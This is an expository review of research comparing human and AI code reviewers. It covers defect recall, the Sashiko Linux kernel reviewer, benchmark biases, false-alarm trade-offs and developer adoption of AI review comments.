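*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports an experiment in which reviewers performed worse on larger and more complex changes. Reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding defects spread across different places, such as two discounts in separate files.

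File order also affects which defects reviewers find. In the experiment with the discount function, 61% of reviewers found the level 2 mistake when its file came first and 36% when it came last. For the missing "break", the shares were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be chance. Nearly three quarters of the participants said that position had not affected whether they found the discount defect. In real pull requests, later files also get fewer comments. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name may affect whether reviewers find a defect in it.

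Evidence that longer reviews catch more defects is mixed. In the 2022 security experiment, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the logged passwords, and those who reported more interruption were less likely to. Review time made no measurable difference to finding the weak method in that experiment, or to finding either defect in the file-order experiment. The extra time may not explain the password result, since careful reviewers may take longer.

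None of the modern experiments here gave reviewers nearly as much time as Fagan suggested, though. For systems code, he suggested preparing at 125 lines an hour and inspecting at 150. At those rates, four people would each spend about two hours and twenty minutes on the 160-line security change, or more than nine hours in total. Inspections of business applications went four to six times faster.

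Knowing the code, or the type of defect, probably matters more than general experience. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* cites a finding by Porter and colleagues that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the review procedure made almost no difference. Basili and Selby's most expert professionals found more defects than the rest, but the intermediate and junior groups did as well as each other. In the file-order experiment, years of programming and reviewing did not predict success. The only uninstructed person to find the logged passwords worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about that mistake.

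### When an agent wrote the change

Agents now write many of the changes that people review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, only agents had reviewed another 23%, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

This looks like neglect, but much of it comes from which projects the agents work in. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written changes in the same projects:

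| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| A person visibly took part | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed by people only, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that give an agent instructions | 26% | 2% |

People took part about equally often, but on agent-written changes a quarter of their comments told an agent what to do, for example to fix a failing test. The remaining comments range from detailed criticism to a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so the table doesn't show how closely anyone read the code. A maintainer can also read a change and accept it without leaving any record of having read it.

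Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 207 projects through 1.02 million pull requests, from before they used AI reviewers until after they adopted agents. Reviews became faster in two of the three groups of projects. When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, the agents usually did the inspection and a person replied with one short comment. In one case the person could not reproduce the bug but thought the fix looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it.

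Zhong and colleagues conclude that the extra speed did not bring better quality. They measured quality by "review smells", which are signs of a poor process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a decision that takes over two days. In the periods with AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the gap came from one smell, which occurs when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that uses one AI reviewer for every change will have this smell automatically. The result is therefore weak evidence about quality, and the study did not count defects.

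In a survey of 239 practitioners, reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they trusted AI-written code less at first, but they described much the same checks as for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Estes and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated and paid attention to whether its logic was correct. They also cite developers who say that agents' output is hard to review and who rely on shortcuts such as trusting passing tests, which is risky when the agent also wrote the tests.

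None of these studies measured how many defects people missed in AI-written code. Estes and colleagues plan an experiment that would mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, which is much closer to the data needed to compare people with AI reviewers.

### The human baseline

Adding reviewers also changes the baseline. In the file-order experiment, 26 people found both defects, and about 25 would have done so if finding one had nothing to do with finding the other. Success therefore seems to have depended less on general reviewing skill than on what each person happened to notice. Two such reviewers working separately would find the level 2 mistake about 74% of the time, versus 49% for one. But ten uninstructed reviewers with a 3% chance each would find the logged passwords only about 26% of the time, and colleagues who share habits would probably do worse.

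The published figures also measure different things. Aetna's 82% is a share of all the errors anyone found in a program, including obvious ones, while the planted-defect studies measure success on one or two mistakes that the researchers chose. There is no single human recall figure, so anyone claiming that AI outperforms people has to specify which people, how long they had and what they knew. Given comparable defects, an AI reviewer with 50% recall would find far more than the uninstructed developers in the 2022 security experiment, about as many as the instructed ones, and many fewer than Aetna's inspectors.

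## Tests of AI reviewers on defects already known

Most tests of AI reviewers use defects from a project's history. Researchers pick a bug fix, trace it back to the change that introduced the bug, and give the AI that earlier change. Then they count how often it reports the bug. In the shop example, the AI would receive the change that added the coupon discount, and it would succeed if it pointed out that a member with a coupon is charged a negative amount.

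An agent's score depends on which old bugs the researchers accept, because some "fixes" reflect a change of mind about what the program should do. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a test in which agents search for bugs on their own, hides the original bug report and accepts only bugs that an agent could recognise from the repository. It accepts a new input check if the input used to produce a wrong value, corrupt data or cause a crash, but not if the program used to handle that input in a well-defined way. A bug that produced a price of −10 would probably qualify. A fix that changed the price from 40 to 20 would not, unless the repository contained the shop's rule for combining discounts.

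Researchers must also decide whether a comment describes the known bug. Many have a second language model compare the two. Others run code, for example by requiring an input that makes the faulty and repaired versions behave differently, which makes the result less open to dispute.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than 35 million lines of code, and its maintainers accept more than 85,000 changes a year. Developers send each proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list, where maintainers review it. Google engineers built Sashiko, an AI reviewer for these patches, and Google donated it to the Linux Foundation. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that reviewing code, not writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects.

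The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, the project's documentation, lists eleven stages:

1. Work out the purpose of the change and look for design flaws.
2. Check that the code does what its description promises, and look for missing pieces.
3. Trace the execution, looking for logic errors, unhandled failures and off-by-one mistakes.
4. Check that the code releases memory and other resources correctly.
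5. Look for races and deadlocks between threads.
6. Look for security flaws.
7. Check how driver code handles the hardware.
8. Merge duplicate concerns from the first seven stages.
9. Compare the concerns with suspicions that earlier stages dismissed, and keep only those that survive a check against the code.
10. Try to confirm the remaining concerns, remove false alarms and estimate severity.
11. Write a polite email to the mailing list.

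The first seven stages are meant to improve recall by telling the model what to look for, much as one sentence of instruction helped the human reviewers tested by Braz and colleagues. Two of these stages target missing code and races, which coverage cannot reveal. The next three stages are meant to improve precision. Paf (2026), a Lustre file system developer who has contributed to Sashiko, considers it easy to connect a model to a review program and thinks the value lies in the multi-step process that validates the findings.

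When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the change that introduced the bug. Sashiko's developers took the 1,000 most recent commits (accepted changes) with such a line and tested whether Sashiko could find the bugs. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of them. The developers did not filter the commits, so the set presumably includes some bugs that no reviewer could have recognised from the patch.

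Sashiko's developers are much less sure about its false alarm rate. Based on a limited number of manual checks, they estimate that it is well under 20%, and they say most of the false alarms fall in a grey zone. They also warn that Sashiko may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next.

*Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Google has since redesigned the process. Sashiko now gathers the modified functions and the code that calls them, and a planning stage decides which specialist checks the patch needs. Up to seven specialists work in parallel, and each submits a list of concerns and a separate list of concerns it investigated and ruled out. A lead verifier audits both lists, passes on bugs that the code clearly demonstrates, and sends doubtful cases to separate agents for individual examination.

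In November 2026 Google reported that Sashiko, now using Gemini 4 Carbon, found 75.8% of nearly 1,000 old kernel bugs that had passed expert human review, up from 53.6%. The model and the process both changed, and the set of bugs may have too, so the two figures don't show how much each change contributed.

### Is it already better than people?

The Linux Foundation's documentation claims that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level, because every bug in the test got past human reviewers. People therefore score 0% however good they are, since the test leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught before the kernel accepted the code.

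Suppose that patches contain 100 defects, of which people catch 60. The test set comes from the other 40, and a tool with 53.6% recall finds 21 of them. The test doesn't measure how many of the 60 the tool would also find, so its recall on all 100 could be anywhere from 21% to 81%. To match people's total, it would have to find at least 39 of the 60 they caught.

The conclusion depends on how good the human reviewers are. The table gives the lowest and highest numbers of defects out of 100 that the tool could find.

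| Defects that people catch | Tool finds 53.6% of the rest | Tool finds 75.8% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 to 63 | 61 to 81 |
| 40 | 32 to 72 | 45 to 85 |
| 60 | 21 to 81 | 30 to 90 |
| 80 | 11 to 91 | 15 to 95 |

If the tool finds 53.6% of the defects that people miss, it must find more defects than people do when they catch fewer than about 35 in 100, even if it finds none of the ones they catch. At 75.8%, the threshold rises to about 43 in 100. The claim could well be true, since many of the human detection rates in the modern experiments are below 43%. But kernel maintainers are experts who know their code, and nobody has measured what share of defects they catch.

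The low ends of these ranges are plausible if AI and people notice different things, as they seem to. A tool could then find half of the defects that experts missed but fewer than half of the ones they caught. If the same defects were hard for both, the tool should find at least half of the ones experts caught.

Test sets of this kind have two other biases. They omit defects that nobody has found yet, which may be the subtlest of all. They may also include bugs that developers fixed only because an AI tool had pointed them out, and these would raise an AI reviewer's score because AI can already find them. Google links one such tool, Sashiko, to more than 2,000 kernel commits in 2026.

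### Benchmarks built from human comments

A benchmark can also have the opposite bias. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called c-CRAB from comments that human reviewers had made on 184 pull requests. They turned each comment into an automated test that fails on the original change and passes once the comment has been addressed. They then had an AI tool review the pull request, had a coding agent revise the code according to the tool's remarks, and ran the test.

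In one example, a function checks whether a keyboard layout for a chat program is a valid list of rows. The reviewer noticed that the function would crash on a list containing just the number 1 instead of reporting an invalid layout. OpenAI's Codex raised the same problem in quite different words. The agent then fixed the code, and the test passed.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | All tests passed (of 234) | Tests that run the code passed (of 42) |
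|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |
| People | 1.3 | 100% | 100% |

All four tools together passed 41.5% of the tests. Zhang and colleagues see a clear gap between AI tools and people, but the human score is 100% only because the tests come from comments that people made. The tests leave out anything those reviewers overlooked, just as Sashiko's test leaves out anything reviewers caught. A second person reviewing the same changes would also have scored far below 100%, though the researchers did not try this.

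Most of the tests don't concern defects in the sense used here. Of the 234, 192 check the text of the code for an expected change without running it. In one case, Claude Code and the human reviewer both objected to a 200-character limit on a text field. Claude Code suggested raising the limit, but the reviewer wanted no limit, and Claude Code failed because the test checked for the reviewer's solution.

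The 42 tests that run the code are more relevant. The best tools passed 16 of them, or 38%. In the earlier example, people catch 60 defects. A tool that found 38% of those, plus the 21 they miss, would find 44 in total. With the newer Sashiko figure, it would find 53. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from different tools and projects, but it illustrates how a tool could score high on the defects people miss and still find fewer defects overall than people do.

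Zhang and colleagues also read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% useful, including many that matched no human comment. *PROBE* (2026) similarly concludes in its subtitle that frontier coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench* from known bugs in large Python projects, tracing each bug to the pull request that had added the lines its fix removed. They used a language model to discard bugs that a careful review could not have prevented, kept 584, and checked 174 of those by hand. The benchmark shares Sashiko's bias because all of these bugs had reached the projects' code despite whatever review took place.

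Two kinds of reviewer were tested on the 174 bugs. One read each change once, and the other was told to look again for bugs it had missed.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one reading | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2, repeated search | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, one reading | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated search | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% |

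The 4% precision is low partly because Pereira and colleagues count a comment as correct only if it identifies the one known bug, so a comment that reveals a different real bug lowers the figure. The last column also counts other valid suggestions, so it better reflects how much of a developer's time the tool would waste. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made these judgements. When GPT-5.2 searched again, it found ten more of the 174 bugs, but the share of worthless comments rose from about 16% to 34%.

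CR-Bench also excludes many of the defects that matter most here. It leaves out bugs whose fixes only add lines, because there are no removed lines to trace to a pull request. This excludes missing cases, such as the shop's absent cap on discounts. It also leaves out bugs whose faulty lines came from several pull requests, although interactions between changes made at different times are among the hardest defects to see.

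The low recall may partly be due to what the reviewers could see. The single-reading reviewer worked from the change and its description, while Sashiko can search the surrounding code. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a later version, still recommends that teams use review agents to assist human reviewers, not replace them, and test the agents on known defects first.

### Direct comparisons with paid reviewers

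A fairer comparison gives people and AI the same code, as OpenAI researchers did in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers then trained a model related to GPT-4 to write similar critiques. The model found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

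The model also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Teams of contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. So the earliest clear AI lead was in recall, and people still helped with precision.

The code consisted of short chatbot answers that weren't part of a larger project, and the reviewers were contractors with no stake in it. Maintainers reviewing a change to their own program would have more knowledge and a harder task. The models are also long obsolete. Sashiko's tests, c-CRAB and CR-Bench use newer models on real projects, but none of them gave human reviewers the same task, so their results cannot replace a direct comparison between AI and human reviewers.

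### Bugs that break a rule without a crash

Anthropic's red team tested whether AI can find logic bugs, in which a program violates a rule that it should always obey but gives no obvious sign of failure. The −10 price is an example. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model and reports that the simplest worked best:

- Agentic code review: the model reads the code, suspects a mistake and tries to demonstrate it.
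- Informal correctness proofs: the model tries to argue that the code always obeys a rule, which can expose a case where it doesn't. No computer checks the proof, unlike in formal verification.
- Assisted fuzzing: the model helps a fuzzer to generate inputs.
- Symbolic execution: an engine treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead to a violation, with the model directing it.

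*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, eight in a library that reads PNG images, and four in two data compression programs. The model received the faulty code but not the fix, and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any input in any run made the faulty and repaired versions give different results.

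In the blind condition, the model had to work out the broken rule from the code. In the informed condition, the researchers told it the rule. Claude Mythos 5 found this many of the 21 bugs:

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The oracle problem also explains the large difference between the columns. The model found almost every violation when it was told what the code should do, and about half otherwise. In the first case it received the exact rule, while the instruction that helped Braz's reviewers named only a broad category of defects. A project that writes down its rules would probably get much more from an AI reviewer than one that doesn't.

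The same results help to explain why the simple methods worked best. In the informed symbolic execution trial, the model had already done the hard part when it identified 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them. Fuzzing probably did badly because logic bugs seldom cause crashes. Anthropic's researchers attribute the success of language models to their ability to infer what code is supposed to do, form hypotheses and test them.

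Fuzzing remains valuable for other kinds of defect. Groß (2026) found in *Fuzzers vs. AI* that Google's AI system Big Sleep and Google's fuzzer each reported vulnerabilities that the other missed.

The researchers also tested nine models on blind code review. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The oldest of these models is little more than a year older than the newest.

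The sample is small, and 17 of the 21 bugs came from only two projects. Old bugs and their fixes may also appear in a model's training data. The team checked for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. However, a model that cannot recall a bug by name might still recognise code that differs from the repaired version it has seen. The test for success is strict in that running the two versions proves that an input triggers the bug, but it is lenient in that the model receives no penalty for 999 useless inputs. A developer reading 1,000 reports with one real bug among them would judge the result less favourably.

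In a separate round, the researchers found new bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run in the kernel, and Caliptra, a security component for chips. So the methods can find bugs that no training data could contain. But recall can't be calculated in a search for unknown bugs.

### What false alarms do to a good reviewer

Recall on known defects doesn't measure how often a reviewer raises false alarms on correct code, which is most code. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. A reviewer with 54% recall flags 27 of the faulty ones. If it also flags 10% of the 950 clean changes, that adds 95 false alarms, so only 22% of its 122 reports are real.

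*Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) provides measured figures for this trade-off. Its system, which examines code without running it, caught 76% of the faulty code but flagged 50% of the correct code. When the researchers relaxed its rules, the false alarms fell to 20%, but it caught only 42% of the faulty code. Applied to the same 1,000 changes, the figures look like this:

| Recall | Clean changes flagged | Real reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
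|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 10% | 27 | 95 | 22% |
| 42% | 20% | 21 | 190 | 10% |
| 76% | 50% | 38 | 475 | 7% |

"False-alarm rate" can therefore mean two different things. Sashiko's developers estimate its rate at under 20%. They checked reports by hand, so they probably mean that fewer than 20% of its reports are wrong. In that case, it would produce fewer than seven false alarms here alongside its 27 real reports. If they mean that it flags up to 20% of clean changes, it could produce 190 false alarms, and only one report in eight would be real.

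A reviewer with 22% precision may still be worth using. If checking a report takes 15 minutes, the team spends about 30 hours on the 122 reports, or a little over an hour for each defect it catches. A defect that escapes review often takes much longer to trace. The system with 76% recall finds 11 more defects, but checking its reports takes 128 hours, so each extra defect takes almost nine hours to find. Developers will also probably stop reading its reports once they find that 93% of them are wrong.

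Running the reviewer several times and pooling the reports, as Anthropic did, catches more defects but also flags more clean changes. If the runs were independent, three runs of the 54% reviewer would catch 90% of the defects but flag 27% of the clean changes, and the share of reports that identify real defects would fall from 22% to 15%. In practice the gain in recall would be smaller, because the model misses some defects every time.

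False alarms can do more damage when the AI also proposes a repair. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models on judging programs, first with only a verdict and then with an explanation and a fix. The models caught nearly the same share of faulty programs either way. When they correctly rejected a program, 93% of their fixes passed its tests, or 85% on the strongest tests. But all six rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix. The paper estimates 2 to 5 extra false alarms per 100 programs if 10 are faulty, depending on how the programs are labeled. Of the edits to correct programs, 17.5% broke the program or stopped it from running.

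In the example of 122 reports, a team that automatically applied every proposed edit would repair about 25 of the 27 faulty changes and break about 17 of the 95 clean ones. The team would notice some breakages at once because the program no longer ran, but others would be new defects in a program that still ran. The 17.5% breakage rate comes from a different set of programs, so a real project might do better or worse. Even so, it is worth having a reviewer who can reject edits.

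Some programs labeled "correct" were faulty. The researchers confirmed this with inputs that made the programs fail, so some of the models' apparent false alarms were correct reports of defects. Such mislabeling is common in these tests, since a program often counts as clean only because nobody has found a defect in it.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes the same criticism of announcements of AI bug finds. Anthropic reported that security contractors largely agreed with its Mythos model's severity ratings, but did not say how many false alarms the model produced before anyone selected the results. Without that number, readers cannot tell how much expert work each success required.

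### What kernel developers make of it

Kernel developers can judge Sashiko's false alarms because its reviews and much of its reasoning are public. According to Mitchell, it completes about 1,200 reviews a day across more than 100 mailing lists and emails them to the 70 or more lists whose maintainers requested them. More than 1,500 developers have replied, and Google has used their replies to improve the prompts and verification.

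Across the 18 kernel releases before Sashiko, an average of 3.4% of accepted changes needed a follow-up fix within 60 days. For the two releases since then, 7.1 and 7.2, the figures were 2.8% and 2.2%. Other factors affect the trend, and Google does not credit Sashiko with the whole decline. Two releases is also a very small sample.

Google's comparison of individual patches is more informative. Among 21,500 accepted changes, 0.9% of those with a clean Sashiko review needed a fix within 60 days, compared with 7.6% of those that maintainers accepted despite a critical warning. The warnings therefore help identify risky patches, although large, complicated patches probably get more warnings and have more bugs anyway.

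More than 92% of the changes accepted despite a critical warning needed no fix within 60 days. Some of those warnings must have been false alarms that maintainers were right to overrule. Others may be about rare bugs that will surface much later, as SQLite's WAL-reset bug did.

Even accurate reports can be a burden. Sashiko reads the surrounding code as well as the patch, so it can report old bugs to a developer who only changed nearby code. LWN's *Exelbierd* summarises Brian Exelbierd's analysis, which found that most reviews contain no such comments, but those with any often contain several. Tests on known defects don't count these reports, even though the patch's author may spend an afternoon on somebody else's mistake.

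Conflicting advice caused a dispute in November 2026. Phillip Lougher maintains SquashFS, a compressed file system in the kernel. After a growing number of AI-written bug reports, he prepared 23 patches. Four fixed problems AI had found, and the rest fixed bugs he had found himself by reading and testing. Andrew Morton, another maintainer, then sent him a review by Claude Fable. The model found a real bug, a crash when debugging output was on, but Morton considered most of its other remarks optional.

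OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026) reports that Lougher, who maintains SquashFS, complained that Claude Fable objected to a check he had added to satisfy Sashiko. He also objected to a remark about padding between tables that he said contradicted the SquashFS format as it had stood since 2002, and he said he was close to giving up maintaining the project. This is one maintainer's account of a partly personal quarrel, but it shows a problem that recall and precision don't measure. Even when each tool's comments are reasonable on their own, a developer trying to satisfy two tools can end up making and undoing the same changes.

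Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, is much more positive. *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that he defended AI tools in July after a dispute set off by Sashiko. He thinks even Sashiko's unnecessary questions usually have a reason behind them, and says some of its reports are "deep and subtle, and the AI is 100% correct". He also says a review by Sashiko can increase trust in a patch, including one written by AI.

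## AI reviewers at work on everyday code changes

Most AI reviewers work on ordinary pull requests, where researchers can't measure recall. Instead, they measure how developers respond to the comments.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Some comments contained replacement code that the code's author could accept directly. The researchers counted such a suggestion as adopted if a later commit brought the line closer to the suggested code and the project merged the result. Developers adopted 56.5% of suggestions from people, but 16.6% of those from AI reviewers such as CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot.

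AI reviewers made far more suggestions than people, 88,011 against 25,673, but developers adopted roughly 14,500 from each group. People made 616 suggestions about defects, of which developers adopted about 330, while AI reviewers made 33,019, of which developers adopted about 5,500. These counts miss any defect that a person described without suggesting replacement code, and nearly 80% of the conversations that people started contained no such code, so the totals don't show that AI found 17 times as many defects. Developers also had to deal with some 27,500 AI suggestions about defects that they didn't adopt.

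Authority may explain part of the gap in adoption rates. A human reviewer can often block a change until the author complies, but most AI reviewers only comment.

### How developers answer

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied developers' written replies to CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, in 239 projects from September 2023 to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they answered, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. In 43.3% of the rejections, or about a quarter of all answered comments, the developer said the problem didn't exist. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month.

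These figures cover only the 31,073 comments that received a reply, out of 332,693. Developers may have silently fixed or silently ignored the rest.

| Type of problem CodeRabbit reported | Answered comments | Accepted | Rejected as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong functionality | 13,457 | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| Missing checks on values | 5,496 | 36.4% | 33.8% |
| Logic, such as a wrong comparison | 2,351 | 40.4% | 32.5% |
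| Use of other parts of the software | 1,230 | 33.6% | 40.8% |
| Handling of memory, files and other resources | 572 | 40.4% | 30.8% |
| Timing between threads | 475 | 32.6% | 31.6% |

"Invalid" includes redundant and out-of-scope comments as well as false alarms. The rates differ little between types of comment, but comments about how code uses other software had the worst rate, probably because the reviewer needs information from outside the change. In 43% of the false alarms, CodeRabbit misunderstood the system's overall design, and in another 43% it misread the code it was reviewing. A stronger model should misread code less often, but it may still lack the information it needs to understand the overall design.

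Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, tested its own AI reviewer. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool wrote over 54,000 comments in a year. In one week of July 2025, 38.7% of its comments led developers to change the code in question, compared with 44.45% of human comments.

That gap is much smaller than in the open-source projects, but Atlassian filters the comments first. One model discards comments that don't fit the code. A second, trained on earlier comments and whether developers acted on them, discards those that seem unlikely to lead to a change. The tool is therefore partly optimised for the measure of its own success. The filter could also discard a correct warning about a rare defect if developers tend to put off fixing such defects.

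### What adoption measures

Suppose an AI reviewer notices that a shop's discounts add up to 110% and proposes capping them at 100%. The developer, who knows that only the larger discount should apply, writes that rule instead. The reviewer found the defect, but its suggestion would probably count as unadopted. If it had suggested a clearer name for a variable and the developer had agreed, that suggestion would count as adopted.

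Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a response. In 28.7% of cases the suggested code was wrong, but in 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem another way. If that 24.0% held for every unadopted suggestion, about 37% of all AI suggestions would have led to a repair, compared with the 16.6% that were adopted. It may well not hold, since people ignored most AI comments, and the ignored ones may have been worse.

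Developers also decline some correct comments. In one of Lin's examples, CodeRabbit flagged a new function that didn't handle errors from a server. The developer replied that the project was a prototype and the omission was intentional. That was reasonable, but the function would still have failed when the server did. Lin and colleagues rely on developers to judge whether a comment is valid, and developers can be wrong, as one at Atlassian acknowledged by writing, "Nope we were wrong, the AI was right!"

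Code metrics are no better as a substitute. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions slightly increased cyclomatic complexity on average, while human suggestions slightly reduced it, and they warn that the increase could harm maintainability. But repairing a missing case usually means adding an "if", which raises complexity. For example, capping the shop's discount would raise the price function's complexity from 3 to 4 and remove its worst defect. AI reviewers made suggestions about defects much more often than people did, so some increase in complexity would be expected even if their suggestions were useful.

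Merge rates are even harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests written by coding agents. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, and 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had. The paper concludes that AI should not replace human reviewers. That may be right, but a pull request that no person looks at is likely to be abandoned whatever the AI reviewer writes, and a reviewer who correctly blocks a bad change also lowers the merge rate.

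Chowdhury and colleagues also blame noise. They searched the comments on the 98 rejected or abandoned requests for words that signal important problems, and in 59 of those requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained such words. The most frequent reviewer in this group was GitHub's security scanner, which is not a coding agent. They didn't search the comments on merged requests, so the study doesn't show whether those had less noise.

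*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a static analyser, which checks code without running it, to examine 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents. It found that merging was not a reliable sign of code quality.

### Whether later bugs increased

Google's figures for Sashiko, which link each review to fixes made within 60 days, are the most direct evidence on whether AI warnings predict defects. Evidence from ordinary companies is more limited. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

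| | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Despite this shift, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

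He and colleagues reasonably call this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it reveals little about subtle defects. CrowdStrike's miscount caused no failures for about five months, and SQLite's WAL-reset bug lasted almost 16 years, so neither would have shown up within 14 days. The follow-up measure also misses repairs by anyone other than the original author. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, and the company's data don't show whether those fixes were for old defects or new ones.

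The study can't isolate the effect of AI review because AI was writing more of the code while also reviewing more of it. The totals could have stayed flat because the new code contained more defects and the AI reviewers caught more, or because neither changed.

Other researchers have followed agent-written code for longer, without separating it by reviewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers changed agent-written code less often than human-written code. Their changes to agent-written code were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, while the reverse was true of human-written code. Fewer changes could mean that the code has fewer defects or that people avoid code they don't understand.

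### AI reviewing AI

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI reviewers had commented on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of such cases rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

Usually the same product wrote and reviewed the code. This happened in 208,145 cases, 80% of which were GitHub Copilot reviewing its own work. In 45,269 cases, one product's agent reviewed code from another's, most often Copilot reviewing code by OpenAI's Codex.

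Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products, and two of the other three reviewers compared showed a similar difference. One would expect the opposite if agents simply approved their own work. However, a minority of heavily criticised pull requests accounts for most of the gap, and the changes may have differed in size and difficulty. The number of comments also doesn't show whether any of them identified a defect.

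Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not measure whether the reviews were correct, and they point out that different products may run on the same underlying model. They propose planting known defects in realistic changes, then comparing reviewers built on the same model as the AI that wrote the code with reviewers built on other models. Without such an experiment, this kind of data leaves untested whether an AI author and an AI reviewer overlook the same mistakes. Their records don't show whether a person also reviewed the code.

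### Noise, volume and usefulness

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author. AI did some of the extra reviewing, but people still had less time for each change.

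Atlassian presents a similar change more favourably. Pull requests with comments from its AI reviewer received 2.87 human comments on average, compared with 4.45 for those without. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret this as a lighter workload. That may be right if the AI made the routine remarks so that people didn't have to, but people may also have commented less because they read less carefully once a tool had commented. In a separate test on 1,468 old pull requests, only 7% received an AI comment that made the same point as a human comment in the same place.

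The evidence on speed is also mixed. At Atlassian, the median pull request with AI comments took 14.4 hours to complete, compared with 20.7 hours for those without, and times across the company also fell after it introduced the tool. An earlier industrial study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), found that pull requests took longer to close after a company adopted AI review, although most surveyed developers saw a minor improvement in code quality. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes the research on code review since the arrival of AI as fragmented and conflicting.

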